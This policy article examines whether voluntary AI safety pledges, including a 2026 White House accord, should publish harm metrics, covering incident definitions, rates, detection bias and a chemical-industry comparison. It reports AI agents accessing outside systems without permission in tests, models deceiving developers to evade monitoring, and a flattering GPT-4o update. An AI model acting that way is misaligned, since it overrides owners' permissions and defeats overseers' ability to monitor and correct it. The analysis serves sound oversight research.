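# Harm and incident metrics in voluntary AI safety commitments

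## Conduct rules, incident counts and harm rates

A voluntary AI safety commitment, or pledge, is a public promise about safety that an AI company makes without being legally required to. Most pledges concern conduct, such as testing a model before release, monitoring how people use it, or hiring an outside auditor. Few commit the company to publishing how often its systems harm people. Whether pledges should do so, and whether the law should require the same figures from every developer, is an open question in AI policy that depends partly on what kind of figures a company could honestly produce.

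A *conduct rule* is a promise to do something, regardless of the outcome. A company that promised to test its model and did so has kept its promise, even if the model later injures people. A *harm metric* is a defined, repeated measurement of harm, or of events closely tied to harm, from a company's systems. One example is injuries per million uses, counted the same way every quarter. Scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) are not harm metrics, because they measure how a model performs in tests rather than what happens to the people who use it. Even these scores are scarce. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), compared seven leading models and found only one whose developer had published results on more than two safety and responsibility benchmarks.

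To check a conduct rule, an outsider does a *process audit*, verifying that the promised controls exist and operate. Checking a harm metric requires a *metric audit*, in which the outsider verifies that the reported number is correct and complete, which means searching for events the company did not count.

In this debate, "mandatory" reporting can mean two things. Reporting is *legally mandatory* when a statute or a regulator's order requires it. It is *pledge-mandatory* when a voluntary commitment requires it of every company that joins. A company can avoid a pledge-mandatory duty by leaving the pledge or never signing it. Neither arrangement determines what the company must report. A law can compel conduct alone, and a company can publish a harm metric voluntarily. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) makes a similar separation.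 Its framework for reporting systems has seven dimensions, including the enforcement of reporting, the type of incident, and how far the risk has turned into harm.

A legal duty to report individual events does not automatically produce a harm metric. According to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), reports of serious incidents under the European Union's AI Act trigger individual investigations, but no authority has a mandate to consolidate the reports or share them with the public.

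### What counts as an incident

In the narrow sense, an *incident* is an event in which an AI system caused harm, and a *near miss* is one that could have caused harm but did not. The bodies that define "incident" disagree about whether to include near misses.

*Defining AI incidents and related terms*, a 2024 policy paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), uses "AI incident" only for actual harm and "AI hazard" for potential danger. The harms it covers are injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights and of labour or intellectual property law, and harm to property, communities or the environment. The link between the AI system and the harm may be indirect. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to any of those harms.

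The AI Incident Database, a public collection that opened in 2020, includes near misses. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged "harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. The editors record publicly documented allegations without ruling on every factual claim, but they do require an event. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes a backlog of submissions that pointed to a risk although nothing had happened yet, and proposes filing these separately as "issues".

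Legislators have defined incidents more narrowly. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares their definitions. Under the EU AI Act, a "serious incident" requires realised harm: a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on the most capable ("frontier") models, defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three involve realised harm: injury or death after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), injury or death after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth, which does not require realised harm, is a model deceiving its own developer to get round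 controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act now uses California's definition. An earlier version counted only events on the scale of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage.

Four invented events show how far the definitions diverge.

| Event | OECD | AI Incident Database | EU AI Act | California and New York |
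|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital's triage system misses a heart attack and the patient dies | Incident | Incident | Serious incident | Outside the definition |
| A hiring tool unlawfully rejects applicants because of their race | Incident | Incident | Serious incident, if it breaches EU fundamental-rights law | Outside the definition |
| A chatbot recommends a lethal dose and a pharmacist catches the error | Hazard | Incident (near harm) | Outside the definition | Outside the definition |
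| A frontier model deceives its developer to evade monitoring; nobody is hurt | Hazard, if harm could plausibly follow | Incident only if someone alleges a near harm | Outside the definition | Critical safety incident, if catastrophic risk materially rises |

A company could therefore truthfully report no incidents to California in a year when the AI Incident Database listed dozens against it. The *reporting threshold* is the severity or type of event that triggers a duty to report, and an incident count means little to a reader who does not know the threshold.

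Two people who use the same definition of an incident can still reach different totals. If a chatbot gives the same harmful answer to a thousand users, one person may count one incident and the other a thousand. Sidhu and colleagues list this among the field's unsolved problems. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* offers a partial solution, the "variant", meant for systems that produce incidents in large numbers.

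### From a count to a rate

A harm rate is the number of harmful events divided by a *denominator*, the amount of use or exposure, such as miles, users or runs of an AI agent. A related measure, *prevalence*, is the share of users, messages or items that show a defined feature in a given period.

Suppose recorded incidents from an AI product rise from 100 in one year to 200 in the next, while uses of the product rise from 1 billion to 4 billion. The count has doubled, but the rate has fallen from 100 to 50 incidents per billion uses, so judging by the records, a single use has become half as risky. Both trends are correct, but the count is useful for estimating how many victims there are to help, and the rate for judging whether the product has become safer to use.

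A count of reported harms shows that at least some people were harmed, so Santoro (2026) goes slightly too far in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* when he argues that a count alone cannot be interpreted at all. But he is right about trends. As he writes, if reported harms double, systems may be failing more often, reporting or detection may have improved, or deployment may have doubled. He cites robotaxis as the exception, because regulators can divide crashes by miles driven. In hiring, nearly every Fortune 500 company uses applicant-tracking software, but nobody knows how many individual decisions the software shapes.

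Sometimes a harm rate has several possible denominators. For AI in hospitals, Santoro names three: every output a model generates, every decision in which a clinician responds to an AI recommendation, and every patient encounter in which an AI system is active. In an invented example, a hospital has 10 harmful outcomes, 10 million outputs, 200,000 AI-assisted decisions and 50,000 encounters. Its harm rate is 1 per million outputs, 50 per million decisions or 200 per million encounters. A company free to choose would presumably report the rate per output because it is the lowest.

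Dividing by use still leaves out detection. A recorded count is roughly a product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = uses × harms per use × share of harms that someone detects and records

In the example above, the fall from 0.10 to 0.05 per million reflects a safer product only if the last quantity stayed constant. If that quantity changed, the same records could describe a product that became no safer.

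| Share of harms recorded | Actual harms | Actual harms per million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 10% in both years | 1,000, then 2,000 | 1.0, then 0.5 |
| 10%, then 20% | 1,000, then 1,000 | 1.0, then 0.25 |
| 10%, then 5% | 1,000, then 4,000 | 1.0, then 1.0 |

In the middle row better detection accounts for the whole rise in the count. No additional person came to harm.

Small improvements are enough to produce such a rise, because a harm has to pass several filters before it shows up in a public database. Mengesha and colleagues list six. Somebody must notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, make a record that survives and report it; then the database must pick up the report, and the event must fit its definition. If each filter lets through 80 per cent, about 26 per cent of harms reach the database. Raise each to 90 per cent and the figure is about 53 per cent. The count doubles while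 the world stays as it was. (The percentages are illustrative. Nobody has measured the real ones.)

Companies' automated monitoring also misses some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents.

An incident count also gives a death and an offensive reply the same weight unless its compiler sorts events by severity. The total can fall while the number of the most severe incidents rises.

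### What the AI Index totals can show

The most often quoted numbers for AI harm come from the AI Incident Database via the AI Index: 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. In *The Watchtower Imperative*, Williams and Scurrell (2026) cite these counts as a sign of a widening gap between the pace of deployment and the capacity to assure safety.

The last two figures match the Index, in which Stanford HAI gives 362 incidents for 2025 and 233 for 2024. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) put the 2023 total at 123. A year later Reuel (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, described the 233 incidents of 2024 as an increase of 56.4 per cent, which implies about 149 for 2023. The 2023 total had grown by about a fifth between editions because, according to a footnote in the 2025 edition, the database's editors keep adding incidents to earlier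 years. Comparing the new 233 with the old 123 would give growth of 89 per cent instead of 56.4 per cent.

Late reports are probably part of the reason. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, studied 75 self-driving-car incidents from the database and found that reports came an average of 170 days after the events. Older comparisons also mix sources, because the 2023 Index used a different collection, the AIAAIC repository. The Decoder's *Incidents of AI misuse are rapidly increasing* (2023) noted that tracking had improved along with awareness, so older incidents might be underreported.

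The choice of database affects incident counts more than any revision does. Stanford HAI reports that the OECD's monitor, which automatically gathers news reports in many languages, recorded 435 incidents in January 2026. That is more than the AI Incident Database held for all of 2025. Human editors vet entries for the AI Incident Database, which leans towards English-language media and conspicuous events. The OECD's monitor contains many duplicates. Mengesha and colleagues explain that its software groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so a story that resurfaces a month later with a lawsuit can be counted as a new incident. They searched part of the monitor's data for US chatbot cases involving suicide or self-harm in 2025 and found 77 matches, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general trend pieces.

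Both databases show a steep rise, which is some evidence that public reports of AI harm are increasing. Their agreement is weak evidence of anything else, because both draw on much the same press coverage. Reuel attributed the 2024 increase to wider use of AI and greater public awareness, and added that awareness may itself prompt more reports. Between 2023 and 2025, the yearly total of incidents grew by a factor of 2.4. Over roughly the later two years of that span, ChatGPT's weekly users grew about sixfold, from about 140 million to about 850 million, according to figures that Mengesha and colleagues collected. Dividing incidents by ChatGPT users would not show whether AI is getting safer, because the incidents also include wrongful arrests after face-recognition errors, car crashes and deepfake scams, and no single measure of exposure fits them all.

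So the series cannot show whether AI systems have become more dangerous per use, or whether the typical incident has become more serious. It also cannot be used to compare companies fairly, because a well-known developer attracts more reporters. Williams and Scurrell object that the totals are severe underestimates because companies have commercial reasons to stay quiet, and they are very likely right. But an undercount of unknown size can support a claim about the trend only if the undercounting stayed constant, and the revisions and the growth in press attention suggest that it did not.

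People still want such claims. In 2026 a post on the database's blog called deepfake fraud a default business model. Abraham and colleagues recount that four days later the *Guardian* ran a headline about fraud on an "industrial scale" and attributed the finding to a study.

### Estimating harm and exposure separately

Mengesha and colleagues have proposed a better way to use public data. Sean McGregor, who co-wrote the database's editorial guide, also co-wrote the paper, so some of the sharpest criticism of raw counts comes from the people who compile them. The method borrows from epidemiology and compares two periods.

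1. The analyst writes a *monitoring question* with four parts: who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm, and over what time. This forces the choice of numerator and denominator into the open before anyone looks at data.

2. The analyst estimates total harm and total exposure in each period, separately, and grades the evidence for each estimate. The best grade is direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as mandatory crash filings. Next comes a combination of partial sources, with incident databases as a floor, since true harm cannot be lower than what someone has already recorded. Below that, experts give a plausible range.

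3. If the experts' range spans more than a factor of 100, or they cannot agree, the analyst abstains. The authors treat abstention as a finding in its own right, because it shows where data are missing. Otherwise the less certain of the two estimates sets the confidence of the whole result.

4. The analyst compares the growth of harm with the growth of exposure and assigns a label. *Escalating* means that harm per exposure is rising while exposure grows or holds steady. *Mitigating* means that exposure is rising while harm per exposure falls or holds steady. *Concentrating* describes fewer people exposed to a steady or worsening rate, and *receding* a falling rate with flat or falling exposure. A case whose trends the data cannot separate is *unclassifiable*.

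5. Because the estimates are rough, the analyst attaches an uncertainty factor to each. A factor of two means that the true value probably lies between half and double the estimate. A computer then draws many random values within those ranges and tallies how often each label comes up.

The paper's worked case concerns Americans who turn to chatbots while thinking about suicide or self-harm. The harmful event is a conversation in which the chatbot encourages these thoughts or fails to discourage them. No direct measurement existed, so the paper combines traffic data, user numbers and percentages that OpenAI had published about ChatGPT. It estimates that these users had 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, of which 2.4 million and 4 million were harmful. Harm grew by a factor of about 1.7 and exposure by a factor of 3, so harm per exposure fell to about 0.56 of its earlier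 level (1.7 divided by 3; the paper prints the fraction upside down). The share of harmful conversations fell from 60 per cent to 33 per cent. The paper labels this trend "mitigating", with a weight of 58.6 per cent, against 31.6 per cent for "unclassifiable" and 9.8 per cent for "escalating".

For comparison, the AI Incident Database contained two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. One or two of those twelve were general reports that each represented thousands of cases.

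The result is less reliable than its precision suggests. Both estimates use the same user numbers and the same share of users in crisis. They differ only in the proportion of ChatGPT's answers that fell short in OpenAI's own evaluations. The falling harm rate is therefore based on OpenAI's assessment of its own models, which the authors extend to every other company's chatbot because no other company's figures were available to them. They acknowledge the extrapolation and rate their confidence as medium. They also warn that "mitigating" can coexist with large and growing harm, and here the label accompanies an increase of 1.6 million bad conversations a year.

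The method fails more often for deliberate misuse. Attackers do not declare their attempts, and failed attacks go unreported, so neither cyberattacks nor deepfake scams could be classified. Abraham and colleagues, who sort harms into phases like those of an epidemic, did find an odd denominator for deepfakes. They counted the stars, a kind of public bookmark, that programmers had given to eight deepfake projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, and halved the weight of old stars every two years. That count may track interest in the software, but it is a poor measure of how many people fraudsters tried to deceive.

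Companies hold most of the information these estimates lack: how many people used a system, what they used it for, and how often it went wrong. That is the practical reason for asking developers to report it.

### When the measure becomes a target

The standard worry about asking for such figures is Goodhart's law, which in its common form holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A company under pressure to lower its published incident rate can make its systems less harmful, as intended. It can also lower the rate, probably at less expense, by looking less hard for harm, raising the reporting threshold, or padding the denominator with trivial uses that carry no risk of harm.

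Detection is the weakest point of harm metrics, because a company that invests in finding harm will for a time publish worse figures than a rival that does not. Auditors can catch a false denominator fairly easily by checking usage logs, but they have much less evidence to examine when nobody looked for the harm. Developers can game conduct rules in a similar way, by promising to run tests and then running easy ones.

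## The White House Accord of 2026: controls and audits without numbers

The most prominent AI safety pledge of 2026 consists almost entirely of conduct rules. On 29 September, President Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", with leaders of six companies: Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg), the chipmaker Nvidia (Jensen Huang), OpenAI (Greg Brockman) and xAI (Elon Musk). Trump ordered federal agencies the same day to call AI "super intelligence". Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the document was two pages long and that Trump published it on Truth Social. Over the summer before the signing, models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into outside systems during tests, including, in July, those of Hugging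 Face, a site where developers share AI models.

### The four layers

Each company promised four layers of controls and audits. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the text of each.

1. The company runs "robust internal controls". They monitor what its models can do and whether the models behave as intended, during training and after release, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
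2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the teams and auditors and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

Suppose that monitoring at one of the companies catches an agent logging in to a stranger's server. The internal team confirms that the alarm worked and that engineers have closed the gap. Some months later, the auditor reviews the episode and the board committee reads the auditor's report. Every layer has done its job, but nobody outside the company needs to learn that the login happened or how many others like it there were that year.

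The clause about hacking comes closest to a promise about results, but the full sentence makes it a description of the controls' purpose. A single unintended login would break the clause if it stood alone. As written, a company could argue that it kept the commitment by running good controls, even if they failed once.

The accord contains no common measure of harm. According to Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, it also does not appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method, so each company chooses its own. PYMNTS, a news site that covers payments, reports that the companies face no penalties under the accord and need not publish their audit results. Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). That description is generous, because apart from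 regular meetings about standards and best practices, nothing in the four layers lets one signatory see another's controls.

Penalties might still come from elsewhere. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a largely favourable commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that a public promise could allow the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to punish a company that breaks it. But it also asks who would decide whether controls are "robust", and whether a good audit would protect a company from legal action. The FTC could easily show that a company never hired an auditor, but proving that its controls were not robust would be much harder without a standard to measure them against.

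### Dates, but no standards yet

By early December 2026 the companies had agreed on deadlines for standards but not on the standards. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists what the White House announced after a meeting on 3 December, at which SpaceX appeared in place of xAI. By 31 December each company was to form its internal team, hire its outside auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place. By 31 January 2027 the companies were to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls, and would "aim" to have a board committee meet to review compliance.

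The auditors would start a month before the standards were due, which is a little odd. The announcement also left open whether "minimum internal standards" meant one set for all six companies or six separate sets, and it did not mention harm metrics or publication. In the hacking promise, the White House now spoke of models that do not access systems in "unexpected" ways, where the accord had "unintended". The two words differ because a developer that has seen its agents stray in earlier tests can expect them to stray again without intending it.

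Two of the six companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, have since agreed to slightly stronger language on incidents. They signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) on 9 November, along with seven other companies and the leaders of nine countries. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI did not sign, and neither did the United States. The signatories "recognize the value" of classifying incidents in the same way and of sharing timely information on serious cyber incidents, loss-of-control incidents and "precursor signals of serious harm". Comparable counts require a shared classification, so this is a step towards a harm metric. But recognising the value of these measures is weaker than promising to adopt them, and the information would be shared among companies and governments, with no promise of published totals. The declaration also includes an agreement to publish non-sensitive evaluation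 findings in a standard format, but these are not records of what happened to users.

### How earlier pledges treated incidents

The accord did not drop an older promise to count harm, because the first White House pledge had not contained one either. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* of 2023, which fifteen companies accepted that year and Apple joined in 2024, had eight parts. Three of them bear on incidents:

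- The companies agreed to work towards sharing information with one another and with governments about safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards.
- They agreed to offer bounties or prizes to outsiders who find weaknesses, including unsafe behaviour.
- They agreed to publish a report with each major new model, covering its capabilities, its limitations, the safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

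A company could follow all three without ever totalling the harm its systems had done. Only the third required regular publication, and its report was due at a model's release, when the public had barely begun to use the model. It did not require a later edition comparing the test results with what happened in use.

Companies have also written their own safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities that would lead them to add safeguards. In a comparison from late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI developers on safety, looked for frameworks for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. It recorded "No information found" for all five. This finding concerns public documents, and companies may have unpublished internal procedures. OpenAI told the institute that it had incident response plans and had used its ability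 to withdraw a model when an update made GPT-4o too flattering.

Two of the frameworks included promises to notify a government. Anthropic promised to tell a US agency if a model needed stronger protection than the second level of its safety scale. Google DeepMind said it aimed to share information if a model reached a critical capability level and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Both promises depend on what a model could do, so a less capable model that had already injured someone would not trigger either one.

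The companies do publish figures on misuse. The institute lists eight OpenAI reports on malicious use between February 2024 and October 2025, with numbers of banned accounts and disrupted operations. It also lists an Anthropic web page with counts of banned accounts, appeals and reports of child abuse material. These figures measure enforcement and, like raw incident counts, may rise because detection has improved.

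Firm reporting duties existed in late 2025, but outside these companies' own frameworks. For the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, the institute cites 2023 Chinese rules that require providers to report unlawful content to the authorities. This duty is aimed more at information control than at catastrophic risk. The nearest equivalent for Western developers is the European Union's code of practice for AI. Its signatories must report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

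### Grading the 2023 pledge

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of any AI pledge so far. It examines whether companies kept their 2023 promises, splitting the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Each indicator is an excerpt from the pledge, such as "external red-teaming" (having outsiders attack the model to find its faults) or "insider threat detection program". The researchers searched for public evidence up to the end of 2024, using only what the 16 companies had released themselves. A company earned a point if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator and agreed on 75.6 per cent of them. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

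The average score was 53.3 per cent. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83.3 per cent, and Apple, the last to sign, came bottom with 13.3 per cent. Of the other companies that would sign the 2026 accord, Anthropic scored 80.0, Google 76.7, Meta 66.7 and Nvidia 50.0 per cent; xAI had not joined the earlier pledge. The weakest area was the protection of model weights, where eleven companies scored zero. (The paper gives the average there as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 in another. The company scores it reports add up to the lower figure.)

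These scores measure disclosed conduct, as the researchers acknowledge. A zero can mean that a company did nothing or that it did the work without disclosing it, and apart from the model reports, the companies had never promised to publish evidence. The scores also could not show whether the pledge had changed a company's behaviour.

The 30 indicators were taken word for word from the pledge, which contained no harm figure, so none of them would change if a company's product injured more or fewer people. Some results show that a good score for conduct can be a poor measure of harm. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with two child-protection organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Companies scored 92.2 per cent on labelling AI-generated audio and images, largely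 because half of them made no audio or image models and passed automatically.

The researchers recommend that future pledges specify a goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. They also recommend that companies report on what they did, for example after six months. The 2026 accord improves on the 2023 pledge by adding an outside auditor. But it includes no duty to publish, so someone repeating the study on the accord would have even less material to read.

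### Turning one promise into a number

The promise that models will not access systems "in unintended ways" is specific enough to measure. A harm metric for it needs an event, a denominator, a severity scale and a time period. Here is one possible version, which no company has adopted.

| Part | Possible definition |
|---|---|
| Event | A model acts on a computer system, account or person outside the limits of its task and without the owner's permission, whether or not it succeeds |
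| Denominator | Agent runs with network access, counted separately for tests, internal use and customers' use |
| Severity | 1: the attempt fails. 2: the model gains access but does no damage. 3: someone loses data, money or a service. 4: someone suffers injury, or critical infrastructure fails |
| Period | Calendar quarter, by date of the event, with earlier quarters corrected after late discoveries |

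A *run* here is one agent's attempt at one task, from start to finish. Levels 1 and 2 are near misses, and levels 3 and 4 are incidents in the narrow sense.

The word "unintended" causes most of the difficulty because the accord does not specify whose intention matters. If a customer instructs an agent to break into a competitor's network, the customer intended the access, but the developer did not. The definition in the table counts that case because the network's owner never gave permission. A developer might reasonably want to report it on a separate line, since preventing misuse requires different controls from preventing an agent from exceeding its instructions.

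Figures of roughly this kind exist for one set of tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times in July 2026 with seven models. In August it disclosed that some agents had acted against real people and organisations outside the test. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. The table gives the breakdown, with some entries calculated by subtraction.

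| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 19 |

The result depends heavily on which event is counted. Counting runs gives 8.2 per cent, while counting actions gives 15.6 per 100 runs. AISI treated all the actions as one security incident because they clustered into a few connected behaviours and came mostly from a single agent's sustained activity. It also found no real-world harm, so under a definition that requires harm the number of incidents is zero. Each figure is correct under its own definition, so a pledge would have to specify the definition before counting begins.

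The overall rate also depends on which models AISI tested and how often. If it had run the five other models ten times as often, again without an event, the same 10 runs would have been 1.9 per cent of the total instead of 8.2. A useful metric would report each model separately, so that a company could not lower its rate by adding runs of a small model that rarely produces an event.

Chance also makes the true rate uncertain. With 10 events in 122 runs, the Wilson interval, a standard formula, gives a 95 per cent range of about 4.5 to 14.4 per cent. This range is probably too narrow, because the formula treats runs as independent and AISI found that some runs had influenced later ones.

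### What a zero would show

Suppose that all 122 runs had passed without an unsanctioned action. The company might want to announce a rate of zero, but the data would support something weaker. If the true probability of an event in each run is *p*, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no events in *n* runs is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The highest rate still plausible after a clean record is the value of *p* at which this chance equals 5 per cent. That value is very close to 3 divided by *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For 122 runs, it gives 3/122, or about 2.5 per cent.

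A model that produces an event in one run out of forty would still have about a one in twenty chance of completing 122 tests without one. Over a million runs, it would produce about 25,000 events. The five models with no events in AISI's tests had only 44 runs in total, so a true rate of almost 7 per cent is also plausible for them.

None of these rates applies to ordinary use. AISI deliberately gave the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous cyber activity. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty instruction made it seem impossible within the permitted limits. Nobody told the agents to leave outside systems and people alone. The public cannot buy the models in this configuration, and these conditions probably push the rates above what customers would see. AISI warned that it could not yet estimate how likely such behaviour is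 elsewhere.

Other differences work the opposite way. Customers start far more runs than a testing institute does, and some of them want the agent to break in. Developers are also less able to detect incidents. After the alarm, AISI's staff checked all the runs with automated scans and expert review, which a developer could hardly do for every customer's transcripts. Even at AISI, the behaviour began on 25 July and the alarm came on 28 July, so a count on the evening of 27 July would have been zero. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models entered organisations' systems during the companies' own tests, and that some of those organisations never noticed, which suggests that a metric cannot rely on victims to report incidents.

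### Harms too rare to count

The problem with zeros is also the best argument for conduct rules. Some of the harms that worry the signatories, such as a pandemic from an engineered pathogen, have never happened with an AI system's help, and one occurrence would be too many. By the rule of three, a developer would need about thirty million runs without a catastrophe to show with 95 per cent confidence that one occurs in fewer than one run in ten million. If the claim were false, the developer might find out through a catastrophe. It would also have to repeat the runs for the next model, because a clean record for one model is poor evidence about a more capable successor.

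Controls can be in place before any harm occurs. The Cato Institute commentary on the accord argues that audits may expose a flawed process before it does damage. If something does go wrong, it says, the audit record would help a court tell recklessness from an accident. A harm metric offers neither benefit for a type of event that has not yet occurred.

Counting precursors partly answers this. A catastrophe caused by an agent that takes over computer systems would probably come after many smaller unauthorised intrusions, and AISI's figures show that these can be frequent enough to count, at least under permissive test conditions. The "precursor signals" in the Paris Declaration are the same idea. But nobody knows how many minor intrusions correspond to one disaster, or whether the ratio is the same for different models. A falling precursor rate would be reassuring about agents that stray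 in familiar ways, but it would be little evidence about new kinds of failure. Useful precursors are even harder to find for biological weapons, because undetected plots can't be counted. The argument for conduct rules therefore largely succeeds for catastrophic risk, but it is much less persuasive for harms that already happen every week, which companies could count but don't.

AISI is not a party to the accord, but its July tests are a good case for judging what a process audit can do. AISI used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations but not in this one, and it had no monitoring designed to watch this one as it ran. A careful auditor comparing the set-ups in June could have spotted both gaps and might have prevented the episode. An incident rate could not have helped then, because there was nothing to count yet.

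The accord's auditors assess whether controls work "as intended", and AISI's did. The agents did not break out of the sealed test environment, the internet access was a deliberate choice, and the security team contained the problem within about an hour of discovering it. An auditor who looked no further would have passed the set-up. The fault was in the design itself, which AISI says it had not reconsidered quickly enough as models became more capable. An audit that measures a company against its own intentions is least able to catch this kind of fault, and the accord supplies no outside standard to use instead.

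Even a thorough process audit does not show how large the problem is. An auditor can confirm that a monitoring system is running, but cannot tell what share of unauthorised actions it misses without planting some and counting how many it catches. Passing the audit also does not show that harm has fallen. The fullest evidence on whether certified management practices reduce harm comes from outside AI, notably from the chemical industry's Responsible Care pledge.

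The six companies pledged to hire auditors by the end of 2026. Those auditors will presumably see the logs needed to compute an incident rate. Counting incidents would add some work, mostly in agreeing on what an incident is. Without a count, two companies could receive equally clean audits even if one's agents strayed in 1 of 1,000 runs and the other's in 1 of 20, and a hospital choosing between their products would have no way to learn of the difference.

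## Responsible Care: a chemical-industry pledge measured from outside

Responsible Care is a programme of safety and environmental promises that US chemical companies have made since 1988. Like the White House accord, it began as a set of conduct rules, and since 2005 it has also required outside auditors. Under US law, chemical plants must report their toxic releases and serious accidents whether or not their owners belong to the programme. Economists have used those reports to compare members with non-members, a comparison nobody can yet make for an AI pledge.

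### From codes to certificates

The American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association, launched Responsible Care in 1988 and requires every member company to take part. Public trust had collapsed after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) cites polls in which favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so a careless company could damage the reputation of a careful one. The programme seems to have eased that problem, though this does not show that plants became cleaner or safer. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) found that an accident at one company did more harm to other companies after a major industry crisis, and less once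 the programme existed.

Members adopted six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but did not specify how much. As King and Lenox point out, a company could comply by redesigning its production or by using less paper in its offices. Each member's chief executive signed a yearly self-assessment. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but by 2000 it had never done so.

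Outsiders found the promises hard to check. Members had promised to make their safety and environmental policies public, so in 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign organisation, telephoned 192 member plants with nine questions about them. According to Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, 58 per cent responded, and only 17 per cent of those answered all nine. In 1996 the association introduced reviews by industry peers. When the group repeated its survey in 1998, a quarter of the plants were willing and able to provide the information.

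The peer reviewers checked whether a company had suitable management systems. They did not look for breaches of the law or measure emissions (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*). By 2002 the law also covered 75 per cent of the programme's original activities, up from 13 per cent in 1988. The association responded by making certification compulsory from 2005. Accredited auditing firms would visit each company's headquarters and a sample of its plants, and the company would have to renew its certificate every three years. The auditors certify that a management system exists and that the company can demonstrate progress. They do not require any particular level of emissions or accidents, so this is a process audit, much like the one the White House accord's outside auditors are to carry out.

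### The records that the law supplied

The Toxics Release Inventory is a public register run by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Since 1987, manufacturing plants have had to report each year how many pounds of listed chemicals they release. In the years the main studies cover, this duty applied to plants with at least ten full-time employees that made or processed 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical in a year, or used more than 10,000 pounds. The reporting threshold therefore depends on how much of a chemical a plant handles rather than on whether anyone was hurt.

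Some chemicals are far more dangerous per pound than others, so researchers weight the releases by toxicity. King and Lenox based their weights on the EPA's rules for accidental spills. Under those rules, a company must act on a spill of arsenic if it reaches one pound, but on a spill of isopropyl alcohol only if it reaches 5,000 pounds. They weighted each chemical by one divided by its spill limit, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol.

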